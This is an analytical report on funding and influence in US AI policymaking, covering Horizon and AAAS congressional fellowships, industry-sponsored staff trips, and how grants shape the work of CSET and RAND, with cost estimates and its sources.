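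Some Horizon fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner was critical of Horizon, so it had no obvious reason to include this unless it was true. Horizon therefore does not appear to accept only people who share its funder's worries about AI. But a few essays cannot show whether sharing those worries improves an applicant's chances. Someone with access to Horizon's applications could check by comparing people with similar qualifications and different stated views to see who received offers. A survey of current fellows would be easier to arrange but less useful, because it could not show whether the mix of views came from Horizon's choices or from who applied.

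### Ten weeks of training, then a search for an office

Successful applicants keep their jobs while they train remotely and part-time for about ten weeks. They learn how the federal government works and practise policy analysis and memo writing. Guest speakers with experience in Washington give advice. The course ends with a weekend in the city, where fellows meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

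Zwetsloot says Horizon does not "impart policy positions on fellows", and a lesson on memo format gives it little opportunity to do so. The speakers and weekend guests probably influence fellows' views more. They are the first contacts for fellows who may know nobody in Washington, and a fellow who asks one of them which AI bills deserve attention will get that person's opinion. A list of the speakers and their employers would be a better test of Zwetsloot's claim than a description of the curriculum.

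In April and May fellows look for a host. They decide which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Horizon says nearly all of them find a place and most receive more than one offer. If so, the fellow mainly chooses the office, which supports Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular ones. But Horizon still chooses which fellows to introduce to which offices, and without a record of those introductions, outsiders cannot tell how often one led to a placement.

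The placements that Politico found in 2023 look strategic at first sight. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the chief allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had just proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee had also taken Horizon fellows. Photographs show at least two fellows inside the Senate's AI Insight Forum that September, a meeting of technology executives, researchers and senators that was closed to the press.

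Fellows may end up with the senators writing AI bills simply because people who want to work on AI policy apply to those offices, and those offices need the most help. Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist with "limited involvement in AI policymaking", according to his spokesperson. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited from Horizon too.

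The funder still has influence even if fellows choose their own hosts. If many fellows care about the same risks as Coefficient, legislators who work on those risks will get free specialists more often than legislators who work on, say, algorithmic bias in housing.

### What a free specialist is worth

Horizon's announcement for 2027 offers a mid-level fellow a base salary of $130,000, plus $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington, a total of up to $153,000 for the year. The announcement does not give the size of the class, but 20 is a reasonable assumption because Horizon's count of other fellows and alumni rose from more than 85 to more than 100 from one year to the next.

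A class of twenty mid-level fellows would cost about $3.06 million a year, not counting Horizon's staff and training costs. Replacing one of them with a senior fellow, whose salary starts at $190,000, would add at least $60,000. Good Ventures' $11.84 million grant would cover nearly four such classes.

Outside funding makes a fellow financially attractive to the host office. A fellow's $130,000 salary equals 6.7% of the average House member's budget of about $1.93 million, and would pay for about one and a half legislative assistants at the median salary of $80,110. It equals 2.8% of the average Senate office's budget of about $4.66 million.

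These percentages somewhat overstate what the office saves. Most House members would never pay $130,000 for an AI specialist, so the fairer comparison may be with the legislative assistant they would otherwise have hired, who would cost 4.2% of the budget. The fellow also needs a desk and some of a senior aide's time. Still, an office that turned down a fellow would have to give up something else to replace the labour, and a member limited to 18 permanent staff would notice the difference.

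Most Horizon fellows had a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Horizon's founder, Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that paying too much would attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards. The 2027 rate is 24% higher, a faster rise than one might expect from his argument, and exceeds the median pay of a House legislative director. A fellow who stayed on as a legislative assistant at the median salary would take a pay cut of almost two-fifths.

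### Who directs the work

Once a placement begins, Horizon pays the fellow, but the host supervises and directs the work. This can include core legislative tasks. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

Several offices told Politico that they remained in charge. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator's fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. The House Science Committee's spokesperson said its fellow worked "under the direction of policy staff". An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Rounds's office did not reply to repeated requests.

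Blumenthal's case drew the most attention because his fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged legislators to license developers of advanced AI. A spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions and put consumers ahead of industry, but would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. In response to the general complaint, Zwetsloot says some people leave AI companies as their harshest critics. He is right that a previous job does not reveal someone's loyalties, but it does give the public a reason to want to know what the person is working on.

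The offices' account of supervision is probably accurate, but it only partly answers the worry. A legislative director can send back a memo that does not suit the senator's politics. She will find it much harder to notice that a memo leaves out a cheaper way of testing AI models, or treats a disputed forecast as settled, since the office took on a fellow because nobody there knew the subject. Supervision therefore protects well against a fellow who openly pushes an agenda, but less well against one who sincerely finds some risks more interesting than others.

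Export controls on advanced chips provide a later example. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most powerful chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during the fellowship his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Examiner also pointed to two profiles on Horizon's website, one of a fellow who did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one of a data scientist who studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them.

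These profiles show that Horizon fellows work on policies that many effective altruists favour. But Banks could have become suspicious of Nvidia's business in China without a fellow, as plenty of Republicans already had. Crediting the fellow with the bill would require evidence such as an early draft, or a colleague's account of what the office planned before the fellow arrived.

Horizon's claim that it pursues no policy goals seems easier to check than the offices' accounts, because an organisation that campaigns for a policy usually says so in public or in a meeting that someone remembers. Neither Politico nor the Examiner reported that Horizon had endorsed or opposed a bill. Horizon's funder does have policy goals, however, even if Horizon itself has none.

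### The comparison with TechCongress

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress, pay for technology fellows in Congress. Travis Moore's TechCongress is a useful comparison because it is older, started with a different donor and covers more subjects. It had placed 140 fellows before adding 16 more in early 2026, according to Roll Call.

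TechCongress' class list, *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, shows the range of subjects fellows cover. Eight of the 14 fellows had AI in their portfolio. The others worked on subjects such as the electricity grid, federal computer systems, cybersecurity and intellectual property. One fellow handled AI and free speech for Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and another worked on consumer privacy for Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. Someone concerned mainly with catastrophic risk would have no special reason to choose this mix of subjects.

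The two programmes nevertheless overlap a good deal. Rounds had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and a TechCongress fellow in 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party have also hosted Horizon fellows, and each had a TechCongress fellow in 2025 who worked on export controls. This supports the view that offices look for free specialists wherever they can find them and assign them to issues the member already cares about. It also weakens the inference that a fellow who works on export controls must be doing so for Horizon's donors.

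Critics who object to a fellow from OpenAI would have to raise similar questions about TechCongress. A member of its 2025 class had recently worked at Instagram, which Meta owns, and went on to handle privacy and antitrust for Senator Amy Klobuchar. At Instagram she worked on protecting users' data and carrying out the company's obligations under consent orders, so she may know better than anyone else in the office where such rules fail. She may also have friends and former colleagues at a company with a great deal at stake, and TechCongress's refusal of corporate money does not affect ties of this kind.

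The refusal also does not make TechCongress financially independent of Horizon. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, a profile in a grants database, lists the TechCongress Foundation among recent recipients of Horizon's grants. The profile does not give the amount, and Horizon's grants to other organisations are small, about $147,000 in total for 2024. But some money from Horizon's donors may have reached TechCongress, which matters to anyone treating it as a control group free of those donors.

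TechCongress, like Horizon, now also places fellows in federal agencies. Alongside the 14 congressional fellows, its January 2025 list has six AI Security fellows in agencies, most of them at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced AI models. One led the centre's work on the security of AI agents, so fellows can evidently run part of an agency's technical work as well as advise on it.

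### Where fellows go next

Horizon says that more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. The previous year's advertisement, which the jobs site Rise copied, gave 100%, but for a broader category that included graduate school. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors that recommends Horizon, also reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. The apparent drop may only reflect a change in definition.

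All these figures come from Horizon or its supporters, and nobody independent has checked them. Horizon did not say in its announcement how many alumni it counted, or whether someone who took a government job and left after three months counts as a success. A larger figure, more than 150 people, comes from Horizon's review of 2025, as quoted by Longterm Wiki. It includes everyone who moved into technology policy through any Horizon programme, not only fellows.

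Even an accurate figure would not measure how many careers Horizon changed. Zwetsloot says he selects people willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, and some of them would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still thought it was "too early" to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Researchers could make a better estimate by tracking the applicants Horizon narrowly rejected and counting how many were working in policy five years later.

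Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress's graduates move into public service or nonprofit organisations. That result looks weaker but is not comparable, because his count covers 11 years, in which people have had more time to leave, and his recruits often come from technology companies that would gladly rehire them. Victoria Houed, who worked in the House Speaker's office, went to the Commerce Department and then helped to start a nonprofit that tries to make government more effective. Moore would count both jobs as successes, although neither kept her expertise in Congress.

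Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that he considers privately funded fellowships broadly positive, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. He also asked why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise it could hire. Zwetsloot largely agrees, and has said that fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution and that he hopes for a day when they "are no longer necessary".

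Horizon is adding other routes into AI policy. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes a programme that offers money and contacts to people who need three to 12 months to change careers, and helps academics find a Washington organisation to work with. Neither programme requires a congressional office to take anyone on for a year, so Horizon could bring many more people into AI policy than there are places on Capitol Hill.

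Some fellows stay on with the office that hosted them for free. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time, and both fellows in the profiles that the Examiner found received offers to continue in government. Congress or an agency then pays the salary, and the donor no longer controls it. But a fellow who wants to work at a think tank might avoid annoying the funder without anyone suggesting it, because several likely employers, including CSET and RAND, have taken large grants from Coefficient or Good Ventures. Nobody has shown that this happens, but a researcher could measure how many fellows face the temptation by using the biographies Horizon publishes to match each fellow's next employer with that employer's donors.

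## Company-funded fellows, staff training and sponsored trips

AI companies also pay for some congressional fellows. The best-documented case is a group of six whom AAAS placed in the Senate in 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money. But companies and their trade groups can reach more people for less money by inviting permanent congressional staff on short trips to offices and factories.

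### Six AI fellows in two months

In July 2023 Craig Mundie had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the chief executive of AAAS. Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, still advised the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. He asked Parikh whether the incoming class of AAAS fellows had any focus on AI. AAAS rarely recruits fellows for a single subject, but Mundie argued that Congress needed specialists before the next class started in September 2024, and Parikh agreed.

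Mundie told Bordelon that he wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, and left them to decide whether to give. He also put in a "small amount" of his own money. He said the fellowship was entirely his own initiative, and OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that he had not acted for the company. Microsoft declined to comment. Google and OpenAI had never given AAAS a grant before.

AAAS emailed a call for applicants on 21 July, with a deadline of 5 August and a start date of 1 September. The email asked for economists, psychologists and political scientists as well as computer scientists, and did not mention who was paying. Ahearn forwarded it to a mailing list of linguistic anthropologists (*Urgent*, 2023). *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, the online post that promoted the Horizon Fellowship, also advertised the AAAS cohort, so the company-funded and foundation-funded programmes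 recruited partly from the same readers.

The six were at work by 5 September, according to *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), a client note from the law firm Akin. Two joined the offices of Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The others went to Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee. Five had doctorates, and two had worked for large technology companies. Akin's list of past employers includes Microsoft and Google, which were also paying for the programme.

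AAAS gave the companies' share only as a percentage, but the sum was probably small. The American Institute of Physics, which sponsors fellows within the same AAAS programme, pays them $91,000 a year. Six stipends at that rate would cost $546,000. The companies' 35% share would be about $191,000, or $38,000 each if they split it evenly. The real cost would be higher, because AAAS also had to train and support the fellows.

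### AAAS's safeguards

Julia MacKenzie, AAAS's chief program officer, said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or which office the fellow joined. AAAS also has written rules, and its *Step 7* reproduces the 2023 form on which applicants had to initial them. Fellows may not give special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay. Those coming from a private company must resign, not just take leave. Fellows must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, although having one does not disqualify them.

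These rules require fellows to leave their old jobs, which protects well against a company placing its own employee in a senator's office. They do less about a fellow who hopes to work at Google the following year, because they don't restrict later employment. They also don't require fellows to avoid subjects that affect their funders, which would have kept an AI fellow paid partly by AI companies from doing most of the job.

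The safeguards also came too late to affect the most important decision, which was to have an AI cohort at all. AAAS created one because Mundie, who advised two of the five corporate donors, suggested it and helped raise the money. He may well have been right that Congress needed the help. But someone who wanted six fellows to work on biased lending software, for example, would have had a harder time finding companies to pay for them.

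Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought the companies' money and Mundie's role together suggested an improper level of industry influence. He objects to fellows working on their backers' issues even if the fellows do nothing wrong. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, said technology companies had long used money to shape the rules in their favour.

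Bordelon reported no case of a fellow changing a bill to suit a donor. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Banking Committee, said nobody should doubt that Brown would stand up to industry. An aide to Wyden said that the senator set the direction of his office's technology work, but that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

AAAS could have avoided much of the criticism by raising the companies' 35% share from other funders. Another gift the size of Horizon's $150,000 might have replaced most of that money. But the fellows would then have depended more on Open Philanthropy's donors, and Stretton, who has also criticised Horizon, would presumably have objected to that too.

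### Who pays for the later cohorts?

AAAS has repeated the programme every year since. Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist in the 2024–25 cohort, joined the majority staff of the Senate Appropriations subcommittee on energy and water. His university, UC Santa Cruz (2024), reported that he was worried about AI's energy use, its biases, its effect on jobs and its ability to produce convincing fakes. A company that wanted friendly fellows would probably not have chosen him, but he is only one fellow, and it is not clear that any company helped pay for his year.

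AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) describes a 2025–26 class of 148 fellows, with 38 in Congress, including six in the AI cohort. AAAS named itself, the Moore Foundation and scientific societies among the sponsors of the whole class, but did not say who paid for the AI fellows. For 2026–27 it renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply to it directly. The announcement, which Vanderbilt University reposted as *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), invites nominations of people who work in industry but does not identify the cohort's donors either.

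It is unclear whether the five companies kept paying after the first year. Their 35% share became public because AAAS answered a reporter's question. AAAS could disclose whether they funded later cohorts by adding one sentence to its press releases.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, a nonprofit associated with Black members of Congress, was much more open about its company sponsors. In 2023 it had one technology fellow with Representative Barbara Lee, "presented by" Google, and another with Representative Bennie Thompson, "presented by" Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation compared this to the logos on racing cars and thought it was probably legal but almost certainly unethical. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, said they had no influence over the choice of fellows or offices.

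Graves is right that a company's name on a congressional job looks bad, but the name also tells the public who the sponsor is. Anyone who met Thompson's fellow could find out immediately that Facebook was the sponsor, whereas they would have had to ask AAAS who sponsored one of its fellows. If other programmes respond to such criticism by dropping a company's name while still taking its money, the public will be worse informed.

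### Three days in Austin

Fellows leave after a year or two, so a company that wants a lasting relationship with a committee has more reason to get to know the committee's permanent staff. From 26 to 28 May 2026, the ITI Institute took ten House aides to Austin, Texas. The institute is the charitable arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members want Congress to override state AI laws.

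The U.S. House of Representatives' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026) for the trip includes an unusually detailed agenda. The aides visited Google, Dell, Amazon, Cisco and the chipmakers AMD and Samsung. At Applied Materials they watched workers assemble the machines that make chips. They saw a supercomputer and a robotics laboratory at the University of Texas, and went to two sports stadiums to learn about energy management and baseball analytics. The institute stated that neither stadium visit included a game.

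The institute said it alone paid for the trip, while the companies provided speakers and access to their sites. That statement does not identify who funds the institute.

It had invited 77 aides because they worked on subjects such as AI, chips and export controls. They included chiefs of staff, aides to the leaders of both parties and lawyers for several committees. The ten who went included three lawyers from the Energy and Commerce Committee, which oversees AI in the House. One of them wrote in his travel request (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that he would learn about AI "from companies that work in this field" and use what he learned in the committee's legislative work.

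The 34 people on the speakers' list were 28 company employees, two people from the trade association or its institute, and four university researchers. None came from a consumer group, a union or a state government, although state governments had the most to lose if the association got what it wanted.

Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, linked the trip to the Great American AI Act, which would bar new state AI rules for three years. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft on 4 June, and the trade association's chief executive praised it soon afterwards. The link is weaker than the headline implies, although the timing looks suspicious. Shaw reported that twelve people travelled and that they returned four days before the release. According to the House filing, two of the twelve did not go, and the rest returned seven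 days before the release. The institute invited two of Obernolte's aides, who did not go, and none of Trahan's.

The draft was so long that most of it was presumably written by late May, so a few days in Texas probably did little to shape it. A trip like this could matter more later, when the committee's lawyers are considering amendments and deciding whose calls to return.

### Trips run by political fundraisers

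The Innovative Future Collective has done the same thing more often. Ashley Kennedy and Tonya Fulkerson, who raise money for Democratic candidates, founded it in December 2024. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that Google and Amazon provide part of its funding. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 people on the group's advisory committee are current or recent corporate lobbyists. At least six of them have lobbied for AI companies or investors such as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz.

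The Collective has taken congressional aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they visited companies such as Meta, Amazon and the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril. It calls the trips educational. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published a list for the Collective's June 2025 trip to San Francisco that includes House and Senate aides, among them Heinrich's technology adviser, and a White House official. A separate invitation list from the U.S. House of Representatives includes an adviser to a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

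"Luxury" fits some of this travel better than the rest. The London group stayed at a five-star hotel in Grosvenor Square, but a trip to Los Angeles in February 2026 was probably more modest. The Collective spent $1,686 per traveller on that trip, according to its filing with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). That included $856 for transport and $598 for lodging, or $299 a night if they stayed two nights.

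The founders' other job is a bigger concern than the hotels. Their firm has raised money for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and works for the Senate campaigns of Jacky Rosen and Haley Stevens. So an aide who turns down an invitation from the Collective is turning down people who may also help pay for the boss's next campaign. An experienced chief of staff would see that connection without being told, though there is no evidence that Kennedy or Fulkerson has ever made it explicit.

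Some offices accept sponsored trips repeatedly. The legislative director for Representative Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI task force, went to Los Angeles with the Collective in February and to Austin with the ITI Institute in May. Lieu himself went on an Aspen Institute trip with five other members of an earlier House task force on AI, according to the conservative Washington Free Beacon's *How the Aspen Institute Helps Deep-Pocketed Donors Influence Congress*. Aspen, whose donors include Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, says it has the final say over who speaks.

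Other groups run similar trips. Software.org, a nonprofit tied to the software industry, organised one to San Francisco in April 2026 on "enabling adoption" of AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) describes trips during the August 2025 recess on which aides met Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX, and notes that watchdog groups are seldom on the agenda.

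### Courses for people who already work in Congress

Think tanks and universities also teach congressional staff about AI, usually without travel. The Foundation for American Innovation runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff and co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network for more senior officials. The network offers dinners, talks by experts and visits to AI companies in San Francisco. According to Transformer, such programmes aim to give staff enough technical knowledge to tell which answers to distrust. Transformer does not identify the donors behind the fellowship or the network. The San Francisco visits could have the same weakness as the Austin trip, depending on who else the participants hear from.

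The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more open about its viewpoint. It advertises its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* as a look at the subject "through a market-oriented lens". In summer 2026 it offered House and Senate policy staff two-hour sessions on six Thursday evenings, each beginning with drinks. The subjects included state and federal regulation, national security, energy, elections and public health. R Street publishes the syllabus but keeps the discussions off the record, and it does not say in the announcement who pays for the sessions.

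Stanford's institute for AI research, Stanford HAI, holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff. It and the university's ethics centre also run a fellowship that has sent students to work in public service since 2023. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* reports that students helped finalise a bill on how the federal government buys and uses AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023), the first group helped develop that year's White House executive order on AI. Both claims come from the university, which has an interest in making the programme sound important. Neither account makes clear who pays the students.

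Horizon's training is mainly for incoming fellows, but outsiders know more about who funds it than about who funds the other programmes. An aide comparing these programmes would learn the most about the organiser's opinions from R Street.

### A fellow compared with a trip

A company with money to spend on Congress could put it towards either a fellow or a tour.

| | Year-long AAAS fellow | Three-day company tour |
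|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least $91,000, at the physics institute's rate | $1,686 per aide, on the Collective's Los Angeles trip |
| Duration | A year of full-time work | Two nights away |
| Access | The fellow works inside the office, under its senior staff | Permanent aides spend most of their time with company employees |
| What the public can see | The programme's name, and sometimes its donors | Travellers, sponsor, agenda and costs, in House filings |

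A sponsor could send 54 aides on the Los Angeles tour for the price of one fellow's stipend. The fellow would do much more work, but for the senator, not the sponsor. A company that mainly wants its own views heard would get more from the tour, because companies on a tour can argue for whatever they like, while AAAS forbids fellows to favour their funders.

The tours are also more visible than the fellowships. House rules require filings that list who travelled, whom they met and what the trip cost, but no comparable filing describes what a fellow worked on. This may be one reason reporters have written so much about the trips. The coverage alone does not show that trips have more influence than fellowships.

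Sponsored trips and fellowships cost little compared with corporate lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, much less than Meta or Google. Ten travellers at the Los Angeles price would cost less than $17,000, or about a tenth of 1% of Google's $16.5 million. The estimated $191,000 that five companies gave for the first AAAS cohort is a little over 1% of Google's total. In its report *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stricter rules, counted 63 Microsoft lobbyists working on AI in 2025, ten times the number of AAAS's AI fellows.

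Given these figures, fellowships and trips are probably not the companies' main route to influence, but the money is not necessarily wasted. A lobbyist may wait weeks for a half-hour meeting with a committee's chief counsel, and the companies spent most of three days with one in Austin.

### Do the people who build AI know it best?

Mundie defended the companies' role by saying that for good policy "you want to talk to the people who actually are doing the stuff". He has a good point, because an aide who has to advise on chip exports will learn things from engineers on a factory floor that are difficult to get from a report.

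But many of the people the aides met in Austin do not build technology. Eleven of the 34 speakers worked in public policy, government relations or public affairs. At the opening dinner, Zoom's chief marketing officer was one of the three people who introduced the aides to the "American tech stack". Some of the builders also work outside companies. Two of the university researchers on the list work at a centre that runs one of the country's most powerful academic supercomputers.

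People can also learn how a system works without learning how it affects others. The Amazon stop was supposed to cover robots, jobs and worker safety in 45 minutes, with a senior operations manager as the only speaker. He would know how the robots move packages, and probably how often people get hurt. But he had an obvious reason to describe the warehouse favourably, and the agenda included no worker or safety inspector who might have disagreed.

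Even where the companies do know best, Mundie's argument is a reason to listen to them but not to let them pay. Senators can ask an Nvidia engineer to explain a chip without Nvidia helping to pay their staff. The House could also have paid to send the ten aides to Austin. At the Los Angeles price, the trip would have cost less than 1% of one member's average annual budget, and the aides could have chosen whom to meet.

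The defence is more convincing for the AAAS fellows than for the trips. An engineer who has resigned from Google and now works for a senator can use what she knows to question the company's claims. Aides on a company tour usually know less than their hosts, and nobody with them is paid to challenge what they hear. The ITI Institute could partly fix this by inviting a critic to dinner with the aides.

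## How grants shape what think tanks study and recommend

A congressional aide who has a week to learn about chip exports will probably start with a think tank report. The report is free, and its author will often come to the office to explain it. The donor who funded it may not have changed any of the text, but donors have a good deal of influence over which topics get studied, such as whether two analysts spend six months on chip exports or on biased tenant screening.

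### From a grant to a recommendation

The way grants shape think tanks' work is easiest to follow at CSET, the Georgetown think tank where Horizon's co-founder once helped hire staff, because its main funder published its reasons for supporting it. In January 2019 that funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET. Open Philanthropy staff predicted in the public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that demands for government action on AI would become more frequent, and argued that good advice could affect how well that action turned out. They also thought national security officials cared too much about having better technology than rivals and too little about accidents.

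CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was a large part of the case for the grant. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. Most of his founding team came from government, universities or business. His director of strategy, Helen Toner, had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, and she became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025.

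CSET says that by 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. Its researchers also testify and give private briefings. In 2025 they appeared before a House Judiciary subcommittee and the Senate Small Business Committee, and briefed congressional staff and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. CSET (2026) claims that its findings directly informed the commission's final recommendations. Senator Todd Young, a commissioner, had earlier hosted a Horizon fellow who focused on the commission, so Open Philanthropy's money probably reached the commission's work through both CSET and Horizon.

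Some of the researchers then go into government, which was one of the grant's stated goals. Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). So taxpayers covered his salary, which they don't do for a Horizon fellow in Congress.

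Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic later supported. The Washington Examiner noted that Dustin Moskovitz, CSET's main donor, had invested in Anthropic, but acknowledged that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan said he followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The timing also supports him, since CSET published its best-known paper on AI chips before Anthropic existed and about a year before the pandemic's chip shortage made headlines.

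### What each kind of grant lets a donor control

| Type of money | Example | Who chooses the work | What the donor controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core funding, or general support | $38.92 million to CSET, August 2021 | The think tank's managers | Whether to renew |
| Project grant | $101,187 to the Center for a New American Security, for work on military AI | Donor and think tank, before work starts | The subject, and whether to fund another project |
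| Money at the director's discretion | $5.5 million to RAND, April 2023 | The director | Which director to trust, and whether to give again |

Core funding looks like the safest arrangement for researchers, though how safe depends on how much comes from one donor. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny at CSET, said core funding let researchers pursue important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables."

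CSET said Open Philanthropy increased its support by $42 million in 2021. The grant pages list slightly more: $8 million in January, according to Good Ventures, and $38.92 million over three years in August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. With the original $55 million, that makes about $102 million, or nearly $15 million a year through 2025. In October 2024 the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $275,000 for 12 months, also as general support (Hewlett Foundation, *Georgetown University*). That was less than 2% of Open Philanthropy's yearly support, so CSET would have lost relatively little if Hewlett had been unhappy with its work and left, but most of the staff would have needed new jobs if Open Philanthropy had left.

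A project grant gives a donor more say over the subject, but the think tank can survive losing the grant. Discretionary money appears to give the donor the least control, and how much control depends on how well the donor knows the person who will spend it.

### CSET finds other donors

In CSET's annual report for 2023, Murdick promised to diversify its funding and warned that policy discussion could "drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance". Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs, and many people who worry about catastrophic risk favour it. Murdick would probably have chosen a different example if he had been afraid of CSET's main funder.

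CSET's donors in 2025 look very different from those in 2021. Its 2025 list shows gifts of at least $1 million each from Craig Falls, an individual donor, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Eric Schmidt and Hewlett gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave smaller amounts, and Nvidia gave less than $15,000. Coefficient Giving is not on the list. The list may exaggerate the change, because it covers only gifts made that year, and CSET may still have been paying salaries with some of Good Ventures' large 2024 grant.

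CSET's *Funding Policy*, which covers gifts over a longer period, still lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the top category, at more than $10 million. The Musk Foundation is in the next category down. These donors disagree about much, so CSET could now risk displeasing any one of them more easily than it could in 2021.

### RAND's president and his discretionary money

Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left for the White House, and five months later Open Philanthropy still gave CSET $38.92 million. It also began funding RAND, a much larger research organisation, after Matheny became chief executive there.

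The first gift was $5.5 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy says Matheny used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Politico reported another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Open Philanthropy lists a biosecurity gift of $14 million, which may be the same gift, later increased. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* records another $2.5 million in April 2024 for the training programme and research fund.

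Matheny put another $6 million gift, from August 2024, into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*). The gifts total at least $42 million, including $2.5 million from May 2025 and a separate $5 million that Open Philanthropy lists.

Matheny could formally spend all of this as he wished, but his choices often matched the interests of whoever recommended the gift. Open Philanthropy's head of biosecurity recommended the $14 million, and Matheny spent it on biosecurity. Its head of AI governance recommended the first $5.5 million, and Matheny spent it on technology policy. Matheny and Open Philanthropy may have agreed on this beforehand, or Open Philanthropy may have known him well enough not to need an agreement. His uses for the May 2025 gift ranged more widely and included RAND's graduate school and a new centre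 for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

RAND as a whole depends little on Coefficient. RAND's *How We're Funded*, updated in October 2026, reports revenue of $469.7 million in fiscal year 2025, about 71% of it from federal agencies. The May 2025 gift equals about 0.5% of that year's revenue. RAND also lists the Charles Koch Foundation among its funders, and only $2.9 million of its revenue came from private companies. But philanthropy has grown. RAND received $59.2 million in contributions in 2025, while *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy’s Most Important Partners* gives a figure of $9.9 million for around 2020. The two figures may not count the same things.

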